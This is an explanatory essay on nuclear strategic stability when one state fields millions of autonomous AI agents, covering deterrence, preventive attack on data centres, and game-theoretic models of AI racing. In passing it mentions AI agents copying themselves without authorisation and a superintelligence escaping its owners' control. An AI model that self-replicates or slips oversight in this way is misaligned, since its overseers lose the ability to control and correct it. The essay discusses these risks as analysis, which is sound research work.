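# Strategic stability when one state gains autonomous AI that runs continuously and copies itself

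## What the capability is and what strategic stability means

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms against each other. The term comes from the Cold War nuclear standoff. People now also use it to discuss what would happen if one nuclear-armed state gained a huge workforce of AI agents (programs that pursue long tasks without a person directing each step) and its rivals did not.

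In a hypothetical case, two states have nuclear missiles, and one of them, the leader, also has the computing power to run a million such agents day and night. Some of the agents look for flaws in the military networks of the other state, the rival. Some search satellite images for missile launchers, and a great many do research on sensors, materials and better AI. Nobody has fired anything, and the rival's missiles work as well as they did last year. Its government still has to judge whether they will deter anyone in five years, and decide what to do if they might not.

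*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, illustrates how a weapon can lose its value as a deterrent without itself changing. In its example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond where planners would have expected it to be at the end of that boat's service. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast.

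### Four properties

The million agents combine four properties that can come apart, and each would trouble a rival in its own way.

Speed means that agents observe, decide and act faster than people can. This leaves a rival less time to understand and answer an attack, which strains nuclear command and control (the people, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes the fear that a state could lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces. A state with that fear might plan to launch on warning or give commanders launch authority in advance.

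An AI that runs continuously never stops work for sleep or a change of shift. Horowitz points out that tired people make deadly mistakes in war, and that an uncrewed bomber could stay in the air for weeks or months and an uncrewed submarine at sea for years. A rival that protects its missiles by moving them around would no longer have hours when the search for them is likely to be slack.

The owner of one trained agent can copy it and run many, without the years it takes to train another engineer or analyst. The limit is inference compute, the computing power used to run AI models rather than train them. Pruet and colleagues propose to track it for each country as a sustained rate of useful output at a given quality, along with the time a government would need to redirect that output in an emergency. An agent may also start more copies of itself, either on its owner's orders (authorised self-replication)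 or on its own initiative (unauthorised self-replication, which raises the separate question of control). Copying makes the leader's capability harder for a rival to estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and the leader's effective workforce could grow sharply between one intelligence estimate and the next.

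Self-reconfiguration means that an AI system changes its own software, tools or division of labour to suit a task or an opponent. A defence that worked against the system in March may fail in April, and what the rival learned by watching it goes out of date. Self-reconfiguration is a weaker notion than an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to design successively better AI systems, because a group of agents could reorganise itself effectively without any of them becoming more intelligent.

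Autonomous AI combines general skill with the ability to be copied and reconfigured, and this combination is newer to nuclear affairs than speed or endurance. Militaries have used computers for early warning for decades. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported an American attack that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the report was an error. But no one could have reassigned Oko to research submarine detection or started ten thousand copies of it to help.

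Most of the literature refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and to superintelligence, which would far exceed those people. The capability described above does not strictly require either. A million agents with the skill of a good professional might greatly change a military balance, or a shortage of laboratories, test ranges and useful work might limit their effect. Arguments that assume superintelligence do not necessarily apply to them.

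### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good, whereas defence means beating the attack off. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could beat off a nuclear attack by the other, yet attacking made no sense because the victim would destroy the attacker in turn. This kind of deterrence was also cheap, as Jervis estimated that the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

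All of this assumes that the attacked state still has nuclear weapons it can fire. Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike, and the standard example is a submarine that nobody can find. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables all of an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent uses them. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, the economist Thomas Schelling compared the two sides to duellists. If both are sure they will live long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither gains by firing early, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will.

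*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, puts this in one line of algebra. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the opponent, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the outlay on the attack. A state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

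V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

As an illustration, suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π, the chance of a clean strike, is 1 per cent, the prize has to be worth 10,000, a hundred times the damage. At 50 per cent it has to be worth only 102, and at 90 per cent about 12. Secure second-strike forces keep π close to zero. Most fears about AI and nuclear weapons are that π will rise, or that some government will come to believe it has.

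### Stability in a crisis and in peacetime

Crisis stability concerns the days or hours when war already looks possible. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. The vulnerable bombers and missiles of the 1950s came close to making crises unstable, because the side that fired first could destroy weapons that would otherwise hit it. Jervis adds that the decade would have been even more dangerous if decision makers had understood their own position, because they would have felt more pressure to fire.

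Arms race stability is a peacetime condition in which neither side gains by rapidly building up its forces or capabilities. Before 1962, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev was content with a limited force of long-range nuclear weapons. Early that year, he learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton counts the resulting fear of a first strike among the causes of Khrushchev's decisions to send existing missiles to Cuba and to authorise a major build-up of long-range forces.

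Acton treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on different timescales. In both, a state acts because it fears its weapons won't survive an attack. It can fire them within minutes or put them on alert within hours, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. It can move weapons within months and build more over years. This framework is useful for AI because the leading state's AI research workforce might prompt a rival to start moving or building weapons long before any crisis.

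People have long disputed how broadly to define strategic stability. Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 on a narrow meaning, the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike. Acton's definition is also narrow. Neither quite covers the AI case, where the attack people discuss most is a strike on data centres by sabotage or conventional missiles. Horowitz uses a looser definition, in which the states concerned perceive a stable balance of power and nobody needs to start or escalate a war except by deliberate choice. The AI debate needs this wider sense, which includes incentives to strike first by any means. The wider sense is somewhat less precise, and Acton's complaint that loose definitions leave people arguing at cross purposes applies to a fair amount of what people now write about AI.

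### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis illustrates it with the land-based missile. Such a missile can retaliate against cities, and it can also destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack. A government that buys more of them as insurance therefore threatens its opponent whether it means to or not. Missiles on submarines work differently. They are not the weapons one uses to hunt other submarines, so one side can build as many as it likes and the other has no military need to respond. (Jervis concedes that it may respond anyway, for the sake of appearances.)

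The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Jervis calls a world "doubly dangerous" if attack has the advantage and the preparations look the same. Peaceful states then have to arm like aggressors, and crises turn into wars. If the preparations look the same but defence has the advantage, the dilemma is milder and cautious states can often coexist. If they look different, other states at least get warning of an attack.

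Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical. A data centre full of agents working on magnetic sensors could be developing them for hospitals or for hunting submarines. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack, which determines whether it produces Jervis's worst world or the milder one in which defence has the advantage.

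It also matters how dangerous it is to fall behind. Jervis argues that states can wait and see if they could survive being cheated or surprised. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Much of the present disagreement about AI is likewise about whether a state can safely let a rival get ahead.

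### Reciprocal fear, and two kinds of early attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that would both rather not fight can keep increasing each other's fear. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Nuclear planning in the 1960s had this structure. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in that decade consisted entirely of pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that the Americans also planned to pre-empt. Early American plans did rely heavily on pre-emption.

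The surprising result of Schelling's (1980) model of the spiral is that the layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing to the danger. The model gives each side 1 for peace, h for a successful surprise attack, −h for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If the other side means to hold back, a side that waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph and a side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h, so waiting is better as long as P is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, for example, waiting is better until the chance of such a mistaken attack reaches 50 per cent. Above that threshold, a side attacks, and its opponent, foreseeing this, attacks too. Below it, both sides can see that the danger is too small to justify attacking.

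Schelling first reproduced the spiral by assuming that the players act on nerves rather than calculation, so that each side's fear makes it more likely to shoot and the other side notices. He then found that calculating players can also fall into the spiral if they have to rely on imperfect warning systems. Under the simple formula, a technology that made surprise more rewarding would lower the risk governments could tolerate, even if they never panicked and their warnings were never faulty. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, reduces the tolerable risk from 50 per cent to 10.

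Reciprocal fear leads to pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because its rival seems about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later, such as an attack on a data centre before its AI agents deliver anything. Writers on AI often confuse the two, and Pruet and colleagues use both words for a trailing state's attack on the leader's AI programme. The difference matters for remedies. Well-hidden submarines greatly reduce the fear behind pre-emption, but they do less about prevention, because a government can be confident that its submarines are safe today and still be unsure whether they will be safe in ten years.

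### Who has it

"A world with autonomous AI" may mean that only the leader has the capability, that both states have it unequally, or that both have it equally. These are different strategic situations, and it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to another by mistake.

Pruet and colleagues sketch a two-nation case roughly like one in which only the leading state has this capability. The state that is permanently behind can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, it loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will even on nuclear-armed rivals, the incentive to attack is much stronger. The leader may also attack to keep what it has. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,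 consider preventive war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

When both states have the capability but one has more of it, the size of the gap may matter. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a state with ten times the computing power would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leave the question open. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state's best policy depends on both the size of the gap and the harm that a superintelligence would do if it escaped control. Inequality also makes the term "strategic stability" harder to apply. Acton reports that Chinese writers often take balance and symmetry to be part of what the term means, and conclude that the classic concept does not directly fit relations between China and the United States.

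If both states have the capability equally, most of the motive for preventive attack goes away, because neither expects to be subjugated. But speed and the advantage of surprise remain, so both are still in great danger if whoever strikes first can disable the other's ability to retaliate. The two states also might not recognise that they are equal. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is so hard to measure that two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

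### Late 2026

There is no public evidence that any state has the full capability, but parts of it exist. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they do much of the engineering work on new AI, and the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. Most of those laboratories are private companies, so a government that wanted to lead would have to obtain the capability from firms or build its own. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. In February 2026 they also estimated that AI chips in the United States could produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written contain. They judged that either the models were not good enough then or nobody had yet worked out how to turn that much output into national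 power.

Governments have to act on expectations, and there are four competing views about what they should expect. The first is that a decisive lead is so valuable, and losing it so damaging, that racing is rational for the leader and preventive attack is rational for the rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a version of this argument in which the state that comes second in the race to AGI can no longer threaten a second strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that threats of sabotage can preserve stability under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance by disabling it. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear retaliation limits what any lead can achieve, because even a state with enormous economic and conventional superiority could not safely invade a nuclear-armed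 one. The fourth view relies on restraint, reassurance and resilience, with different emphases in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). The hope is that war will seem unnecessary both to a rival that does not expect the leader to override its interests and to a leader that can ride out an attack.

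## The view that a decisive lead makes racing and preventive attack rational

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the recommendation as a sign of how many Americans believe that a race is already under way. People who hold this view expect one big effort to produce a technology that overturns the balance of power, as the atomic bomb did, and they want their own country to get it first. A rival that believes the same has a reason to race too or, if it can't win, to wreck the leader's programme while it still can. Racing and attacking can both be rational, in the narrow sense that they follow from each government's goals and expectations, and still leave everyone worse off.

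### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they set out the argument for it. The argument has four premises: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors don't will gain a decisive advantage; a country's security and prosperity depend on who that is; and somebody else is already racing or soon will be. AGI would lead to military dominance through the economy. AI systems would take over most labour, large groups of them would speed up research and production, and the leader would use its superior wealth and technology to build superior weapons.

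To anyone who accepts all four premises, holding back looks foolish. A state that holds back may end up in its rival's power if the rival races, and gives up an outright win if the rival doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did.

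Another argument for racing appeals to people who fear the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to work on safety, and that Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. The argument has some merit, since a state two years ahead could pause for six months without falling behind, which it couldn't do in a close race. But the plan depends on China not acting to stop the United States while the lead grows. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government at an acceptable cost.

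A small calculation in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates how strong the incentive to race can be. Suppose that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A government that cares above all about its own survival will build, because the 10 per cent risk is the smaller one. This result depends almost entirely on treating extinction and Chinese dominance as equally bad. A government that thought extinction three times as bad would hold back, unless it also thought China much more likely than itself to lose control. But officials might plausibly reason as the calculation assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and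 colleagues, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is one of a few people who argue that faster development of AGI could make the strategic balance more stable. Most writers on racing expect the opposite, mainly because of what a race would lead the losing side to do.

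### Why the same premises give the rival a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman's main point is that the argument for racing defeats itself. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first. They then ask how a rival government would behave.

A nuclear-armed rival that expected an American project to cancel its deterrent would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would keep its reply limited. Such an attack would have to come before the superintelligence did. If the rival could still deter the leader afterwards, the advantage would not have been decisive in the first place. (Katzke and Futerman call this attack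 pre-emptive, but it is preventive in the usual sense.)

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might hope to avoid a preventive attack, and find a flaw in each. The rival may not grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then the leader has nobody to race against. The leader may try to hide the project, but the size and power use of its data centres, its supply chains and its researchers are hard to conceal. The rival may hold off because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is too close for the leader to have spare time for safety, which was one of the main attractions of having a lead.

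Tight security doesn't solve the problem either. If spies can steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), the leader's spending also benefits its rival's programme. If they can't, the rival loses its cheapest way to keep up and has more reason to use force. Gathering a government's project into a few guarded sites also makes it easier to destroy in one attack. This dilemma about spying is the most persuasive part of the paper, because it applies to any lead worth stealing and doesn't depend on a government being unusually aggressive or frightened.

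There is little direct evidence of how governments would behave. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The result has some value because it shows that people playing the losing side readily think of attacking. But the players' own cities were not at risk, and people in an exercise may escalate more quickly than a cabinet would.

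Katzke and Futerman argue that even a leading state that escaped attack would face two more dangers. It might lose control of the AI, and it might also lose its own form of government, because an AI that could overpower foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over everyone else at home. They think a successful coup would be far more likely under those conditions. A race makes this worse because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight.

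### A worked example of preventive attack

The rival's choice depends on how well an attack would work, how likely the lead is to become decisive, and how much the rival stands to lose. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

Let W be what an attack costs the rival, including whatever the leader does in reply. The attack stops the leader's programme with probability s. If the programme survives, the lead becomes decisive with probability d, and this costs the rival L. A rival that waits can expect to lose d × L. A rival that attacks can expect to lose W + (1 − s) × d × L. Attacking is therefore better only if

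s × d × L > W.

With s = 0.5, d = 0.4 and L = 100, the left-hand side is 20. The rival attacks if W is 10 and waits if W is 60. If the rival has better means of sabotage and more reason to fear the leader, so that s = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the left-hand side rises to 72 and the rival attacks even if W is 60.

People who write about preventive war in this setting tend to focus on d, how close the leader is to dominance. But s, the chance that an attack would stop the programme, matters just as much in the formula. If L is 100 and W is 60, an attack can't be worthwhile unless s and d are both above 0.6. With these values, even a rival certain of losing everything should still wait if it had only an even chance of stopping the programme.

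The example treats W as known, but against a nuclear-armed leader it is mostly uncertain. If an attack carried a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which the rival would lose 1,000, W would be at least 100, and no values of s and d could justify the attack as long as L was 100. W and s also depend on each other. The rival might lose little by damaging one data centre's cooling system, but might delay the leader by only a few weeks. Destroying every large data centre would set the leader back much further, but would probably provoke much worse retaliation. Mazarr thinks that the threat of sabotage behind MAIM isn't credible short of nuclear weapons. If he is right, the rival can achieve a high s only by accepting a very high W.

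Another difficulty is that an attack may only delay the leader rather than stop it. The leader could then rebuild with better defences and more hostility toward the rival. The rival gains from a delay only if it uses the time to catch up, protect its own forces or negotiate. It may also have alternatives to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, which would reduce d without an attack.

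Timing also matters, but the formula leaves it out. The chance of stopping the programme is probably highest at the start, before the leader has spread its computers over many sites and put its AI to work on defending them. But that is also when the rival knows least about d, so it may have to choose between attacking on little evidence and waiting until an attack can no longer work. The leader can anticipate this and might strike first or try to make a deal.

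### Why a deal may fail

There ought to be a deal that both sides prefer to an attack. When W is 60 in the second case, the rival loses 60 by attacking and reduces its expected loss by 72, so it gains only 12, while the leader has a 90 per cent chance of losing its programme. If the leader promised to use a decisive lead gently, so that L fell from 100 to 50, attacking would reduce the rival's expected loss by only 36, and the rival would wait.

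Nothing would hold the leader to its promise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep its promises later. Even if its leaders are sincere, the state can demand more once it is stronger, and nobody will be able to make it honour the old terms. The other state foresees this and may prefer a war now to a bad settlement later. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misjudges the other. Good intelligence could make matters worse by removing any doubt that the power shift is coming.

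The leader might offer a payment now instead of a promise about the future. In the example, any payment worth more than 12 to the rival would make waiting the better choice, provided the rival received it only if it didn't attack. But once the rival has the money, it faces the same calculation the next month, so it can't easily commit to peace either. Giving the rival chips or trained models instead would shrink the lead and so reduce d. The leader may well refuse, since the lead is what it was racing for.

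AI might produce an unusually bad commitment problem. Industrial growth has usually shifted power between states over decades, which left time for alliances and settlements to adjust. If a state's AI can do research and the state can run as many copies as its computers allow, the shift might take months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accordingly find preventive war particularly plausible where the leading state can't, or won't, credibly commit not to dominate the others. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could help states make binding commitments, but this would help only if the AGI arrived before the crisis and the rival trusted a system that the leader may have built.

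### Would the United States or China do it?

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that preventive war is likely than the argument so far implies. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. But superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency makes preventive war less likely, though it is dangerous in other ways. Destroying a rival's programme might also be impossible. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough, and the other obvious method, striking data centres, would mean attacking a nuclear power.

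They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They cite the RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, who also think preventive war unlikely, but see a greater danger of an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than of one to prevent it. The example suggests one possible reason. A state that already has AGI may be better at sabotage, and the programme it wants to stop is smaller, so s is higher. Its AI may also limit how the victim can respond, so W is lower. If this is right, the usual concern, that the state that is behind will attack the leader, is only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part.

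Rendall and colleagues still take the danger seriously. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over a shift in the balance that was much less than decisive. A state might take a similar risk if its rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan could also turn a slow competition into a crisis, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. Even a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail could be quick to attack.

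Preventive war is the second risk that Rendall and colleagues describe. The first is that the United States may lose the race, since at most one side can win. An American government that starts a race to avoid falling behind may bring about the outcome it fears by turning a competitor with other priorities into one determined to win.

They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the Chinese government does not publicly talk or act as though it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concludes that people and firms associated with the United States have constructed and promoted the story of a race almost entirely by themselves. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies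 that follow from that story. The United States has not acted like a state in an all-out race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions.

The case for racing depends on someone else racing. But a government's public behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions, because one that hoped to win quietly would avoid talking about it. A judgement that China is not racing could also go out of date quickly. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that China, whatever it intended before, might feel compelled to race if the case for racing becomes widely accepted.

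### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Game theorists have tried to determine when racing is rational. Their models are simple enough to check by hand, and readers can usually find the one assumption that produces the result.

Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game. They propose a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table compares one state's payoffs in their game with those in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the prisoner's dilemma.

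| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| This state races, the other holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This state holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether the other state holds back (4 to 3) or races (2 to 0). In the trust dilemma, racing is still better if the other state races (1 to 0), but holding back is better if the other holds back (10 to 2). If q is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is therefore better when q is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so a state doesn't need to be very confident that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even imperfect verification could sustain an agreement.

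The threshold of one in nine is low because mutual restraint is given a value of 10, which nobody has measured. If it were worth only 3, the state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would also hold back. More basically, Katzke and Futerman assume that racing alone and winning is worse than mutual restraint, because of the dangers of war, loss of control and a coup. A president who was sure of avoiding all three would value winning more highly, and would again face a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is more about how likely the winner is to avoid these dangers than about game theory.

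In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one game turns into the other. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

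The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, and 0.3 × 80 is 24. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by going slowly. If c is 40, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is stable once they have reached it. But mutual acceleration is also stable, so they can still get stuck there if they distrust each other.

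In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, which has the same chance of happening in every round. Restraint then has to yield enough in the meantime to outweigh the temptation to accelerate, which is 24 − 10 = 14 in the example with c at 10. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to yield 14 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain when AGI seems far away and hardest when it seems close. Restraint also may not yield more at all, since a country that develops AI faster might earn more from it along the way.

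The hopeful half of this result depends on a demanding condition, which Abraham and colleagues state explicitly: both countries must believe the same things about A, B, x and c. A government that privately thinks c is small will accelerate, and the other will follow even if it thinks c is huge. The countries in their model also cannot attack each other, so the model can explain a race but not a preventive strike.

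### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the previous section's formula for a nuclear first strike, reaches a bleaker conclusion about AGI. As in the nuclear case, a disaster would hit both sides, but in this model its size does not affect whether they race.

Each of two states can deploy an AGI worth V, at an outlay of I. The symbol π, which stood for the chance of a disarming strike in the nuclear formula, is now the chance that the AI does what its owner intends. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that costs each state D. In the simplest version the state that deploys first takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing. The expected payoffs are

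deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the other deploy: −(1 − π)D.

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, the threshold for V is 2, whether D is a hundred or a million.

A state that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would deploy only if V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 102 if D is 100. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by coming second. If D rises to 1,000, the region extends to 1,002, so a greater disaster widens the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss, without making them any more careful.

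The formula that gives 102 also applies to a nuclear first strike, and the two situations differ only in what happens to a state that waits. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds its fire keeps the peace and suffers nothing. Only attacking would expose it to D, so a larger D is a stronger deterrent. In the AGI model, a state that waits suffers the disaster anyway, because the other state deploys.

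The whole result depends on that last assumption. Suppose that when one state waits, the other deploys only with probability r. The threshold becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π. When r is 1, the threshold is 2, as before. When r is 0.9, it is 12, and raising D to 1,000 increases it to 102. So the size of the disaster matters again as soon as there is some chance that the other side will wait too. Even when both sides would share the disaster, its size cancels out only if neither side can influence the other.

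The paper defends the assumption by arguing that it describes a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before the race starts. The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest, because in Abraham and colleagues' game c also cancels for a country whose opponent has already accelerated. The disagreement is about whether the United States and China have passed the point where one side's restraint could affect the other. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the two countries have not yet passed that point.

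States that trust their own engineers more than the other side's are in a worse position. Suppose each thinks its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of working as intended and the other's has only a 50 per cent chance. If D is 100, each believes that deploying first reduces the expected damage by 10. This exceeds the outlay of 1, so each would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. Both can believe this at once, although at least one must be wrong. For the same reason, a limited accident might speed up the race, because it would convince everyone that D is large, and those who think they are safer developers than their rivals would hurry.

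One remedy in the paper is to share the prize. With π at 0.5, D at 100 and I at 1, the winner would have to give up 49.5 per cent of it, almost an even split, before the two states would wait as long as their joint interest requires. Fearon's commitment problem is an obstacle to this remedy too, because a state with a decisive advantage would have to hand over that share voluntarily.

The model leaves out preventive attack, so it is probably too optimistic in one respect. A state that can't avert the disaster by waiting would naturally consider disabling the other side's programme.

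### When sabotage is one of the choices

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), does include sabotage. In its simplest version, the United States and China play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep states from bidding for dominance, but in this game both states carry out the threat.

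Root then adds complications, most of which make things worse. "Wonder weapons" that come with a breakthrough in AGI intensify the competition, as does the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Repetition does too, which is more surprising, because repeated play often helps players cooperate by letting each punish the other later for cheating now. But an AGI race may not last long enough for that to work. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a decisive winner needn't worry about punishment.

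The basic result assumes that sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does, which in the earlier example means that W is low compared with what an attack achieves. This is doubtful if sabotage is likely to fail or to start a war. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate as the competition continues, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root finds a way out of the competition only when the shared danger is large and restraint can reduce it.

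### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues focus more on how quickly the advantage arrives. They argue informally that abrupt gains tempt a trailing state to attack more than gradual ones do. For a formal treatment, they refer to a general review of game theory in defence. A government is calmer when it believes it has time to respond. In the symbols above, d stays low when gains are gradual and rises when they are abrupt.

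The key assumption is that a gradual lead stays tolerable. Katzke and Futerman point out that if a state gained dominance slowly and visibly, the losing states would have time to intervene long before it succeeded. But if a rival can see that it will be at the leader's mercy in fifteen years, d is high however gradual the change. If anything saves the argument, it is diffusion. Katzke and Futerman expect gradual gains to spread across borders, so that no state pulls far enough ahead to dominate. Gradual change also makes the commitment problem milder, because the leader may be able to compensate the rival for each small shift as it happens, without asking it to trust one enormous promise.

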